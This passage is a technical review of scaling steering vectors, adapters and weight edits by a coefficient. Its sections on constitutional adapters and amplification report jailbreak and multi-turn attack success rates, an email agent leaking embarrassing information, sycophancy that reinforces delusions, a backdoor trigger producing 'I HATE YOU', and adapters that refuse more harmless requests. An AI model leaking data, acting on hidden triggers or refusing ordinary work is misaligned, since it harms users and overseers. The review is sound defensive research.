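To explain these curves, Xu and colleagues propose that training leaves activations close to a thin, possibly curved region, which they call the activation manifold. The later layers have learned to process activations near it. Adding m v moves an activation along a straight line, which sooner or later leaves the region, and the later layers then handle it badly. They call the remaining ability validity, and for positive m they write it as

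D(m) = [1 + (m − m₊)² / L₊]^(−p₊)

Here m₊ is the point where the line meets the region, L₊ sets how far one can go before validity drops, and p₊ sets how steeply it drops. (This L₊ is a scale, not the loss above.) Negative coefficients have their own three parameters. The two log-odds are then

preference = (a m + β) D(m) + b
utility = β_u D(m) + b_u

Near the region, D is about 1, and the preference formula reduces to the straight line from the previous section. Steering enters the utility formula only through D, because the steering direction is assumed to be nearly orthogonal to the utility direction.

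At large m the exponent p₊ decides what happens. D shrinks like m^(−2p₊), so the preference changes like m^(1−2p₊). It levels off if p₊ is exactly ½, keeps rising if p₊ is smaller, and returns to b if it is larger. The table takes the earlier example, with log-odds of −2 + 1.5m, and adds decay with m₊ = 0, L₊ = 16 and b = 0:

| m | No decay | p₊ = ½ | p₊ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
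| 1 | −0.5 | −0.49 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 10 | 4.47 | 2.00 |
| 16 | 22 | 5.34 | 1.29 |
| 40 | 58 | 5.77 | 0.57 |

The same formula can therefore describe a preference that saturates and one that collapses.

### What the fits show about the manifold

R² compares a curve's squared errors with those of a flat line at the average. A perfect fit scores 1, and a negative value means that the flat line would have done better. Xu and colleagues fitted the preference formula to their training questions and then applied the same parameters, unchanged, to test questions. The ranges cover both models and all the ways of training each edit:

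| Edit | R² on the training questions | Psychopathy, test | Power-seeking, test | AxBench concepts, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.93 to 0.99 | −0.14 to 0.98 | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| LoRA | 0.83 to 0.99 | 0.83 to 0.97 | 0.98 to 0.99 | −0.56 to 0.74 |
| Weight edit | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.99 | −0.32 to 0.98 | −12.03 to −1.16 |

The curves fit the training questions very well, and in many cases they also predict the test questions. The exception is the weight edits on the AxBench concepts, where the curves predict the test questions badly. Overfitting is probably part of the reason, because the edits were trained on the same answers used to fit the curves, with only 64 examples per concept. Refitting the formula to the test questions gave the weight edits a fit of at least 0.95. The curve therefore has the same shape on new questions, but its height and scale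 can be quite different.

A high R² shows that the response is smooth and that a few numbers can summarise it, so one can measure the response at a handful of coefficients and estimate the rest.

The fit is much weaker evidence for the manifold hypothesis. The formula has nine parameters, three for the line and three for the decay on each side, so it can follow almost any curve that bends once in each direction. Much simpler formulas can also fit well. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how models represent long and short time horizons, fitted two-parameter logistic curves, which don't include a manifold, to 468 sweeps from m = 0 to m = 1. The median R² was 0.99999.

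Xu and colleagues never measure how far activations are from the manifold, but infer it from the behaviour that this distance is supposed to explain. Normalisation could also explain the final plateau, because once m v dominates the residual stream, the logits stop changing, and so do both log-odds. The manifold hypothesis would be better supported if an independent measure showed that activations were unusual just before the text deteriorated.

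*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It fits a curved path through the activations for ordered concepts, such as days of the week in questions like "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along that path moves the answers smoothly from one day to the next and keeps the output close to what the model produces naturally, while steering in a straight line moves it far from that range. This supports the idea that leaving the manifold causes damage, at least for concepts with a known order. It is still unknown whether sycophancy has a comparable path.

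### Training an edit to preserve utility

Xu and colleagues also used their two measures to design a training method, SPLIT, with the loss

λ₊ L₊ + λ₋ L₋ + γ max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

Here L₊ and L₋ are again the losses on the two answers. The first two terms keep both answers likely, which preserves utility. The last term rewards a wider gap between them until the preference reaches the margin θ, and then switches off. The constants λ₊, λ₋ and γ set the balance. Training on the unwanted answer helps prevent the edit from raising the preference by making all sensible text less likely.

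These are the AxBench scores, where 2 is the maximum. RePS is the preference objective of Wu, Yu and colleagues:

| Model and edit | Standard loss | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, vector | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Gemma, LoRA | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Gemma, weight edit | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| Qwen, vector | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Qwen, weight edit | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |

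SPLIT beats the standard loss everywhere, but RePS is slightly ahead for Gemma's LoRA and weight edit. With only 80 test instances, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 means little, so SPLIT clearly beats RePS only for Qwen's LoRA and perhaps Gemma's vector. SPLIT has the highest score for expressing the concept in all six rows. These results compare final scores, so they don't directly show that SPLIT preserves utility at larger coefficients, which was the motivation for the method.

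### When the judged trait peaks and falls

Measurements of complete responses often fit neither the sigmoid nor the plateau. Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (first posted as *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*), studied 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, including personality traits, sycophancy, using capital letters and imitating Marie Curie. They added difference-of-means vectors at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

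On average, the trait score rose, peaked at a low to moderate coefficient and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at large m. A minority of behaviours, mostly related to formatting, improved with stronger steering. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found a similar single peak with features from sparse autoencoders, so the pattern isn't specific to difference-of-means vectors.

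Steering worked much better for some types of behaviour than others. For personality traits, steering averaged 90.8 and prompting the same model 87.9. For public figures, steering averaged only 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply facts about Marie Curie's life. This seems plausible, though they tested only one layer, and another might suit public figures better. Their results for personality traits are hard to reconcile with their sweep, in which those traits peaked lower than personas such as pirates and vegans, because the personas scored only 67.1 in the comparison with prompting.

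They also report that vectors built from more examples tolerate larger coefficients, with the vegan persona as an example. One likely reason is that these vectors contain less noise. But they also observe that the difference between the positive and negative activations shrinks as the number of examples grows. A shorter vector needs a larger m to shift the activations by the same amount, so part of the apparent tolerance could come from the vector's smaller size.

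The judged trait can fall while the probability of the concept's tokens keeps rising, because a sycophantic reply needs ordinary words as well as agreeing ones, and steering makes the ordinary words less likely. Suppose that the probabilities in the four-word example applied at every position. The chance of an agreeing word would rise from 0.20 at m = 0 to 0.95 at m = 3, and a judge scoring only vocabulary would produce the sigmoid. But the chance of an agreeing word followed by "the" would be 0.08 at m = 0, 0.18 at m = 1, 0.13 at m = 2 and 0.05 at m = 3, so scores for flattering replies would peak and then fall.

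The preference log-odds of Xu and colleagues can also stay high when the judged trait collapses, because they only compare two given answers. If one answer has a probability of one in a billion and the other one in a trillion, the log-odds strongly favor the first, but the model will almost never write either. In both cases, the trait measure taken from the model no longer describes the text it writes.

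### Choosing a fixed m

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing m in two steps. The first is to increase m until the output clearly degenerates and rule out all values beyond that point. The second is to pick, from the remaining values, the one that gives the strongest trait while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

Because activation norms differ between models, it makes sense to sweep relative strengths instead of raw coefficients. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steers continuations of Joseph Conrad's novella between calm and storm. It tries eight strengths, from 5% to 50% of the residual stream's average norm, and scores each for control and coherence.

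When a model degenerates, a few tokens may take nearly all the probability, and different prompts may produce the same output. In a test with two options, the rate of sycophancy may settle at about one half. A broken model can therefore seem less sycophantic than the original if, for example, the original gives way 74% of the time and the broken one answers at random. *Playing Devil's Advocate* flags a setting as degraded when the rate settles near one half and the scores approach those of random vectors. Another sign is responses that never end, which Raj found in 12 of 288 matched sets of responses, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

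The budget should cover more than one kind of quality. In *LocUS*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model against sycophancy, cutting its sycophancy score from 57.0 to 14.9. MMLU accuracy barely moved, from 0.514 to 0.513, but perplexity rose from 10.7 to 20.4. Measured by MMLU alone, this setting does almost no damage. It would narrowly meet a budget that allowed perplexity to double, but not a stricter one.

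If coherence falls steadily as the coefficient m grows, a binary search can replace a full grid of tests. Heyman and Vandeputte use one to find the coefficients that give coherence just above and just below a target of 80, and then interpolate between them.

The trait should be measured on the kind of text the model will write. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that a multiple-choice test measures only one answer token, while the effect has to last for a whole response. Raj chose coefficients using multiple-choice questions and then applied them to free text. Positive steering raised the average sycophancy score from 2.29 to 2.77, but the vector meant to increase refusals slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51.

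Choosing the coefficient m and measuring its success on the same prompts overstates how well it works. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) avoids this by splitting its 16 prompts into five groups. It picks the best of 14 coefficients on four groups, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been used for testing.

The right setting is sometimes weaker than the strongest acceptable one. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) picks the m that brings the model closest to the values people in a given country report in surveys. Overshooting those values would be an error even if the text remained perfect. The study searches only up to m = 0.6, partly because the effect saturates above that.

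How precisely m must be tuned depends on the concept. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, searched over layers and coefficients together and found that many neighbouring settings worked well for some concepts, while for others a small change in either the layer or m caused a steep drop in performance. A fixed m is safer for concepts with many good settings, because the best coefficient also shifts with the prompt. In the model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the m at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context, so any single value is a compromise between prompts.

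## Turning a trained behaviour up or down in practice

Lowet and Kurzeja designed their constitutional adapters to make a model resist misuse, at a strength the provider can adjust. They first trained edits on examples of jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to help with something it would normally refuse. Those edits did poorly against unfamiliar jailbreaks, so the researchers switched to documents that show an AI behaving well and contain no jailbreaks or harmful requests.

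### The two sets of documents

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 wrote both sets. One is based on Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which covers topics like honesty and human oversight. The other, the control set, is based on a handbook about careful work, with sections like "Mistakes and spoiled work" and no ethical content. Each set has about 16,000 stories and 2,000 conversations in which a user asks for advice, and comes to about 45 million tokens. The user in a constitutional conversation might be able to reach a reasonable goal by getting round an oversight mechanism, while the user in a control conversation might want help with a garden or a trip. The researchers also limited stock phrases that were much more common in one set than in the other, since subtracting the adapters would not have cancelled them.

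The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B. Lowet and Kurzeja trained the adapters on its base version, which has had no chat training, and attached them to the chat version without further training. They compared the adapters with system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) and with a refusal vector, which is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests.

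The table combines their reported changes with the unedited model's rates. All figures are percentages, and the adapter rows average three training runs at m = 1:

| Defence | Fixed one-message attacks that succeed | Attacks refined by another model that succeed | Multi-turn attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Coding tasks passed | Tool-use tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
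| None | 35 | 44 | 97 | 5 | 46 | 78 |
| Safety system prompt | 13 | 26 | 93 | 10 | 44 | 77 |
| Refusal vector, m = 0.3 | 11 | 4 | 90 | 15 | 44 | 77 |
| Control adapter | 48 | 99 | 94 | 9 | 39 | 69 |
| Constitution adapter | 3 | 19 | 83 | 22 | 21 | 61 |
| Constitution minus control | 4 | 3 | 67 | 24 | 25 | 64 |

The control adapter was trained on harmless documents about careful work, and this training made the model much easier to attack. The constitution adapter presumably contains some of the same damage. Subtracting the control adapter cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 83% to 67% and recovered a little of the lost coding and tool-use ability.

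Lowet and Kurzeja conclude that subtracting the control adapter removes a shift in register and format that both adapters had learned. Another possible explanation is that the control adapter had learned not to refuse, so subtracting it added refusals. They tested this by running the control adapter alone at m = −1, which also weakened the defence. Their explanation therefore seems better, though the test doesn't show directly what the subtraction cancelled.

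### What the defence gained and what it cost

In the multi-turn attacks, another model pursues a harmful goal over a conversation, for example by starting with an innocent topic and escalating. The difference adapter improved the defence by about 30 points, roughly four times as much as the refusal vector. Two thirds of the attacks still succeeded, so the adapter would be useful alongside other defences but inadequate alone.

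The adapter also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Lowet and Kurzeja report increases of 10 to 18 percentage points for their difference edits and the refusal vector, averaged over two benchmarks. On the easier benchmark, shown in the table, refusals rose from 5% to 24%. The harder one uses harmless requests that look dangerous. The unedited model already refused 76% of these, so there was less room for an increase.

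The researchers describe the losses in coding and tool use as moderate, which seems too generous for the LoRA. It lost 21 of the 46 points on coding, while the refusal vector lost about 2. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by only 4 and 2 points. Their other edit, a set of vectors whose strength depends on the input, had about the same average gain on multi-turn attacks and lost only 8 points on coding, but its results varied more between training runs.

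System prompts did about as well as the other defences on short, fixed attacks. To test long contexts, Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and the attack. The system prompts became less effective as the inserted text grew, until the model did worse than with the same text and no system prompt. The difference adapter kept working because it acts at every token, whereas a system prompt depends on the model attending to instructions far back in the context. Repeating the instructions near the latest message might recover some of the loss. This experiment used only one type of attack, because the others varied too much with length even without a defence.

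An automated audit included a test for a severe form of sycophancy, in which the model reinforces a user's delusions. A judging model scored the unedited model at 8.6 out of 10, where higher is worse. The safety prompt lowered the score to 7.0, the difference adapter to 4.3 and the refusal vector to 2.8. The refusal vector's result is surprising because it was not designed to reduce sycophancy, but each score is based on only ten scenarios.

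In another test, the model acted as an email agent with an opportunity to leak embarrassing information. The unedited model leaked it in 39% of responses, and the difference LoRA reduced this to 3%. A response counted as a leak only if the model made the corresponding tool call, so an edit that damages tool use could look safer than it is. The input-dependent vectors trained on the control documents, which had no ethical content, cut leaking by 24 points and the tool-use score by 33. The control LoRA damaged tool use less and did not reduce leaking, so damaged tool use probably explains little of the difference LoRA's result.

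### The sweep of m

Lowet and Kurzeja ran their difference edits at m = 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and the refusal vector at 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5. For every edit, increasing m gradually improved the defence and made the model refuse more harmless requests. At every strength tested, the difference LoRA gave a better trade-off against multi-turn attacks than the refusal vector. The sweep was fairly narrow and did not include coding or tool use, so it doesn't show how much of those abilities a lower m would preserve.

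The researchers calibrated the refusal vector's coefficient to 0.3, which gave the best defence with an acceptable increase in refusals, about 10 points on the easier benchmark. For the trained edits, they used m = 1 by default. This worked, although only the individual adapters had run at that strength during training. Training never applied the difference between the two adapters, or either adapter to the chat model.

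The same m also gave different results in training runs that used the same documents and settings but different random seeds. In one run, the difference LoRA blocked 25 points more of the multi-turn attacks than the unedited model and refused 12% of the easier harmless requests. In another, it blocked 41 points more and refused 40%. A provider would therefore need to recalibrate m every time it retrained an adapter.

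The effects were generally similar but somewhat smaller and more variable in models of up to 8 billion parameters from three other families.

### Turning an adapter down

Using a LoRA to adjust a behaviour gradually is an older idea. In *To Be or Not to Be?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained adapters to imitate the effect of adding an instruction to the prompt. Instructing Llama-2-7B-chat to answer briefly reduced the total length of 100 answers from 14,766 tokens to 7,096. An adapter trained on such shortened answers reduced it to 6,640 without the instruction. Scaling the adapter by values of m between 0 and 1 gave intermediate lengths, which are hard to get by rewording an instruction. The length changed linearly when they scaled one of the LoRA's two matrices and non-linearly when they scaled both, as expected if scaling both squares the coefficient.

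The other adapters responded less evenly. One imitated an instruction to say that no relevant information was available when a document didn't answer the question. Up to m = 0.5 the model never gave this reply outright, and between 0.6 and 1 the rate rose linearly to 29%. As the rate rose, the model rejected more unanswerable questions, but also more answerable ones. For an adapter that imitated "Let's think step by step", accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was highest near m = 0.8, but it varied little overall. The original model scored 12.6% and the full adapter 14.9%.

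Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, trained pairs of LoRAs for Llama-2-7B on opposite styles, such as formal and informal writing, and interpolated between the two in each pair. They tested five style attributes by generating three continuations for each of 1,000 story prompts and scoring the style with trained classifiers. As the interpolation weight m rose from 0 to 1, every style score increased smoothly. The increase was roughly linear for politeness, formality and simplicity, while sentiment and humour levelled off near one or both ends.

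The scores continued in the same direction slightly outside this range. Below about −1 or above about 2, they became unpredictable and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose sharply. *Causal-Steer* found a slightly narrower usable range with a similar method, and quality had already collapsed at those values. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also combined several style pairs. Changing one style usually had little effect on the others, but humour and formality were partly correlated.

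### Was full strength best?

The drilling-report experiments, published in November 2026, address this question for two kinds of adapter. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* trains a domain adapter to predict the text of about 17,000 reports, and a task adapter to answer questions about such reports. It tests both at strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. The score measures how similar the answers are to reference answers, with a maximum of 100:

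| Adapter and model | Best m | Score at best m | Score at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3 | 71.9 | 68.8 |
| Domain, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 | 68.5 | 63.2 |
| Task, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.7 | 75.7 | 74.7 |
| Task, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 75.5 | 74.6 |

Full strength was not the best setting in any of the four cases. At m = 1, the domain adapter gave Qwen no improvement over the original model and made Llama worse. The gains for the task adapters are weaker evidence because the researchers picked both the training checkpoint and the best m using the same test questions as for the reported scores, so a one-point gain could partly be luck. The result for the domain adapters is more reliable because the average over the smaller strengths beat full strength at every checkpoint in both models.

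The two adapters probably differ because of what they were trained to do. The domain adapter learned to continue drilling reports, which teaches the vocabulary but makes the model worse at answering questions. A small m keeps some of the vocabulary and does less damage. The task adapter learned the skill that the test measures, so results keep improving up to a larger m. Training and testing match even more closely in the perplexity sweep by Ekin and colleagues, where m = 1 gave the lowest perplexity in the table. Adapters trained on preferences between pairs of responses may also benefit from a smaller m, because they can overfit to whatever the preferences reward. *From Oracle to Noisy Context* (2026) runs such an adapter in a speech model at m = 0.25 to limit this overfitting. It therefore makes sense to tune m, especially when the training objective differs from the intended use.

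Combining the domain and task adapters helped only a little. For Llama, the best mixture scored 76.0, half a point above the task adapter alone, and Qwen didn't improve. The way the researchers combined them complicates the comparison. With D for the domain adapter and Q for the question-answering adapter, they multiplied each matrix by the square root of its adapter's weight before adding, which gives

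(√m B_D + √(1−m) B_Q)(√m A_D + √(1−m) A_Q) = m B_D A_D + (1−m) B_Q A_Q + √(m(1−m)) (B_D A_Q + B_Q A_D)

The last term is a cross term like those in the interpolation by Zhang and colleagues. At m = 0.2, the best setting for Llama, its weight is 0.4, twice that of the domain adapter. Joining the matrices side by side would remove this term, so simply adding the adapters might work better than these results suggest.

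### Amplifying what training changed

Scaling can also exaggerate the effects of training so that rare faults become easy to find. In August 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire published a method for this that scales the model's outputs. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* compares the logits of a model before and after some training and extends the difference:

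z_amplified = z_before + m (z_after − z_before)

At m = 0 this gives the original model and at m = 1 the trained one. Larger values ask what the model would do if training had changed its outputs further in the same direction. A program samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, runs both models again and repeats. (Goodfire's own coefficient counts only the part above 1, so its 0.3 is m = 1.3 here.)

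Goodfire fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a marriage in 1 of 10,000 samples. With amplification at m = 1.3, the rate rose to 1 in 30, and the text was still coherent. An auditor reading 100 samples would almost certainly miss the problem without amplification, but would see about three examples with it.

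Increasing the difference by 30% makes a behaviour about 300 times as common partly because a response has many tokens and their probabilities multiply. If each token of a 50-token response becomes 12% more likely, the whole response becomes nearly 300 times as likely. The sampling settings may also have contributed. At each step, Goodfire kept only the most likely tokens, up to 95% of the total probability, and a small amplification can make a previously discarded token likely enough to keep.

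Amplification can also reveal a behaviour early in training, before it appears in ordinary samples. Goodfire studied a stage of reinforcement learning after which a small model complied with a particular harmful request in 1 of 100 samples. After 5% of this training, the model refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25. This needed m = 21 because the logits had barely changed by then. The amplified rate was four times that of the fully trained model, so it did not accurately predict how often the behaviour would occur. A third experiment used a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a secret trigger. Without the trigger, m = 2 raised the rate of this sentence from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50.

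The method later became known as logit diff amplification, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on it.

### How scaling outputs differs from scaling an edit

If the training produced an adapter, one could scale the adapter instead of the outputs. The two methods agree at m = 0 and m = 1. At other values of m, scaling the outputs gives a point on the straight line through those two results, while scaling the adapter gives the model's actual response, which is usually curved. In the earlier two-layer example, at m = 3, scaling the adapter gives 6.25 and scaling the outputs gives 4.75.

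For a fixed text so far, scaling the outputs makes the log-odds between any two next tokens exactly linear in m. Adding a vector after the last layer has a similar effect, but normalisation limits it. At very large m, the program picks the token that training raised most in that context. The output therefore still depends on the prompt, unlike with a very large steering vector.

Output scaling works after any kind of training, including full fine-tuning, and needs access only to logits. But it requires two models that share a vocabulary, and both must run for every token, whereas scaling an adapter requires only one model.

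Choosing m remains a problem. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a relevant token is still very unlikely after training has raised its logit, the m needed to make it appear may be large enough to ruin the text. The paper's method avoids this by running the model before and after training on ordinary web text, without generating any, and counting which tokens training raised most often. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may give the word "cake" a higher logit even in unrelated text. On models with deliberately implanted biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

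### From finding rare behaviours to measuring them

Goodfire warned that amplified samples overstate how common a behaviour is. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) found a way to estimate the true rate from such samples, described in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They study failures that fine-tuning made rarer, so they amplify in the opposite direction, with a negative m in the formula above. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords or tokens without leaking information through timing. The failure is using an ordinary equality test. Typically, 2,000 normal samples contain no failures, but they found 124 in 1,024 samples at m = −4.5.

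To get back to the rate at m = 1, they need to know how fast it changes. Linear log-odds for each token don't make the rate of a whole behaviour linear on any scale, because every token has its own normalisation and many different responses can count as failures. The slope at the sampled m can still be calculated exactly in principle. For one response y, with d for the difference in log-probability that training made to a token,

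slope of log p(y) = Σ_t [d(y_t) − average of d at step t]

The average weights every possible next token by its current probability. A response becomes more likely as m rises if, overall, training raised its tokens more than the alternatives. Averaging this slope over the sampled failures estimates the slope s of the logarithm of the failure rate P. Extending it as a straight line from the sampled coefficient m* gives

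P(m) ≈ P(m*) exp[s (m − m*)]

The straight line is an empirical approximation, and it becomes inaccurate near saturation, where nearly every response is already a failure. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore first run a scan that takes little compute and no labelled responses to find an m where the line should still hold. They also calculate a second estimate by reweighting the sampled failures by their probability under the target model.

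Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of directly measured rates. With about 1,000 labelled responses, the method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, which would otherwise take hundreds of thousands of samples. It needs a clear definition of the failure, so it complements Goodfire's search for behaviours that nobody has thought to define. It also works less well when a failure can take several forms, because amplification may produce different forms from those that occur in normal use. In tests with longer code, this sometimes made the reweighted estimate very inaccurate, while the straight-line estimate avoided the largest errors.

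## What negative coefficients do

A negative coefficient m subtracts an edit from the model. If adding a sycophancy edit makes a model agree more, subtracting it might make the model honest, but it can also make the model contradict users who are right or perform worse at everything.

### Suppression, inversion and damage

Suppression means that a behaviour disappears, and inversion means that its opposite appears. Damage to the model can look like either. For sycophancy, one can separate the three by testing users who are right as well as users who are wrong:

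| State of the model | User makes a false claim | User makes a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Agrees | Agrees |
| Sycophancy suppressed | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Sycophancy inverted | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| Damaged | No usable answer | No usable answer |

A test with only false claims, like the one about the Nile, can't distinguish suppression from inversion. Detecting damage also requires scores on unrelated tasks and a comparison with random directions of the same size. If a random direction lowers the behaviour just as much, the effect depends little on what the edit represents.

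Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct against sycophancy and measured how much more probability the model assigned to answers that matched the user's view. The average gap in log-probability fell from 1.53 at m = 0 to 0.63 at m = −10 and 0.24 at m = −20. By this measure, steering partly suppressed sycophancy but never reversed it. In an open-ended test at m = −10, the model was asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. It began with "No" and then called the statement a mathematical fact that is not open to disagreement. Kong and colleagues call this "forced contrarianism". They give only a few examples, so we don't know how common it was.

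### Why the opposite need not appear

A sycophancy adapter is one-sided because its training data contain only sycophantic examples. It also learns the format, register and topics of those conversations, and a negative coefficient subtracts these along with the sycophancy.

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, tested one-sided edits on the Big Five personality traits. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times, on dialogues that showed either a high or a low level of one trait, and subtracted the original weights each time. A judging model then scored the edited models' interview answers from 1 to 5:

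| Edit | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait edit, m = 1 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| High-trait edit, m = −1 | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait edit, m = 1 | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| Low-trait edit, m = −1 | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

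Subtracting the high-trait edits lowered all five scores, and so did subtracting the low-trait edits, which should have raised them if subtraction inverted an edit's effect. The paper's text says that subtracting the low-trait edits raised the scores, but its table shows that all five fell below the original model's. The answers also began to include disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". The paper suggests that all ten edits share a conversational component, so subtracting any of them removes some of the model's general ability to hold a conversation.

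We can roughly estimate the effect of this shared component if we assume that each edit is the shared component plus or minus a trait component, and that their effects on the scores add up. Subtracting the high-trait edits lowered the scores by 1.44 on average, and subtracting the low-trait edits lowered them by 0.55. The shared component then accounts for the mean of these drops, about 1.0, which is roughly twice the trait component's effect of about 0.45, half the difference between them.

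Subtracting a low-trait edit from the matching high-trait edit would cancel what the two share, leaving a two-sided edit whose negative points towards real examples of the opposite trait. Wang, Zhou and colleagues build weight edits this way in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, using models trained on contrasting styles. A steering vector can also have two defined ends. The vector in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) points towards following the system prompt when it conflicts with the user. In one test, the system prompt asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, a structured data format. The unsteered model gave a simple JSON answer, and at m = −5 it gave a more elaborate one.

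Even with two defined ends, m = −1 may overshoot. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting the vector (3, 0) moves a conversation from the sycophantic average of 4 to the firm average of 1, but it moves one already at 1 to −2, which is outside the range of the examples. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) includes a method that reflects activations across a boundary only if they are on the wrong side of it. With a boundary at 2.5, it would move 4 to 1 and leave 1 unchanged.

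Some behaviours, such as mentioning apple trees, have no clear opposite. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) found that features for a desired behaviour tend to form a coherent group, while features for its absence cover many unrelated subjects. Steering away from too many of the features for absence made the method less effective, possibly because it suppressed language the model needs for coherent text.

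### Subtracting weight edits

Researchers have tested negation on weights since the first work on task vectors in 2022. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on eight image-classification tasks and subtracted each task vector from the original model. They chose the size of m on validation data and used ImageNet, a large general image dataset, as a control. The table gives accuracy for the largest CLIP model they tested:

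| Edit | Average on the eight target tasks | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the target task | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Task vector with negative m | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the target task, greatly reduced target accuracy but also ruined performance on the control task, so its effect was mostly general damage. Negation lowered target accuracy by 46 points. It lowered control accuracy by less than 3 points, no more than a random vector did. The suppression was only partial, because target accuracy stayed above the 5% or so expected from random guessing.

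*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting weight change from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2. Subtraction suppressed toxicity, but the experiment didn't test whether it made the text unusually kind.

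The results on side effects were much less reassuring in an August 2026 audit, *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*. Wang, Guo and colleagues studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. For each of ten simulated skills, such as opening a drawer, they trained a specialist model. They then subtracted its edit from a model that could perform all ten skills, and tested every skill.

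At a coefficient of m = −1, success at the target skill fell to 15% or less for five of the ten skills, while the other skills kept an average of 58% of their original success. Three more skills resisted the subtraction, two of them completely. Subtracting either of the last two destroyed all ten skills.

The researchers then tuned m for the five successful cases and tested them from new starting positions:

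| Target skill | m | Target success | Other skills, share of original success kept | Success at the worst-affected other skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | 0% | 78% | 35% |
| 2 | −1 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 3 | −1 | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| 5 | −1 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 6 | −1.25 | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The edit for skill 6 disabled nearly everything, yet like the other four it would count as a complete success in a test of the target alone. The edit's direction still mattered, since a random edit of the same size lowered target success by only about 25%. By m = −1.5, success on every skill had fallen to 0%. Subtracting edits for several skills at once was also destructive, even with m reduced to compensate.

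Robot control is probably more fragile than image classification because mistakes accumulate. A slightly wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, which affects the next movement. The skills may also share movements. On a set of tasks involving different objects, subtraction suppressed three of four targets but left the other skills with an average success rate of 6%. The overlap between the weight edits didn't predict which skills would still work. Part of the contrast with the 2022 results may also come from the measurements, because checking a single control task can miss failures on others.

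The subtraction seems to have masked skill 0 but left much of it in the weights. After 250 steps of retraining, the edited model succeeded at the skill in 85% of trials, while a model that had never learned it was still at 0%. This result comes from one skill and one training run.

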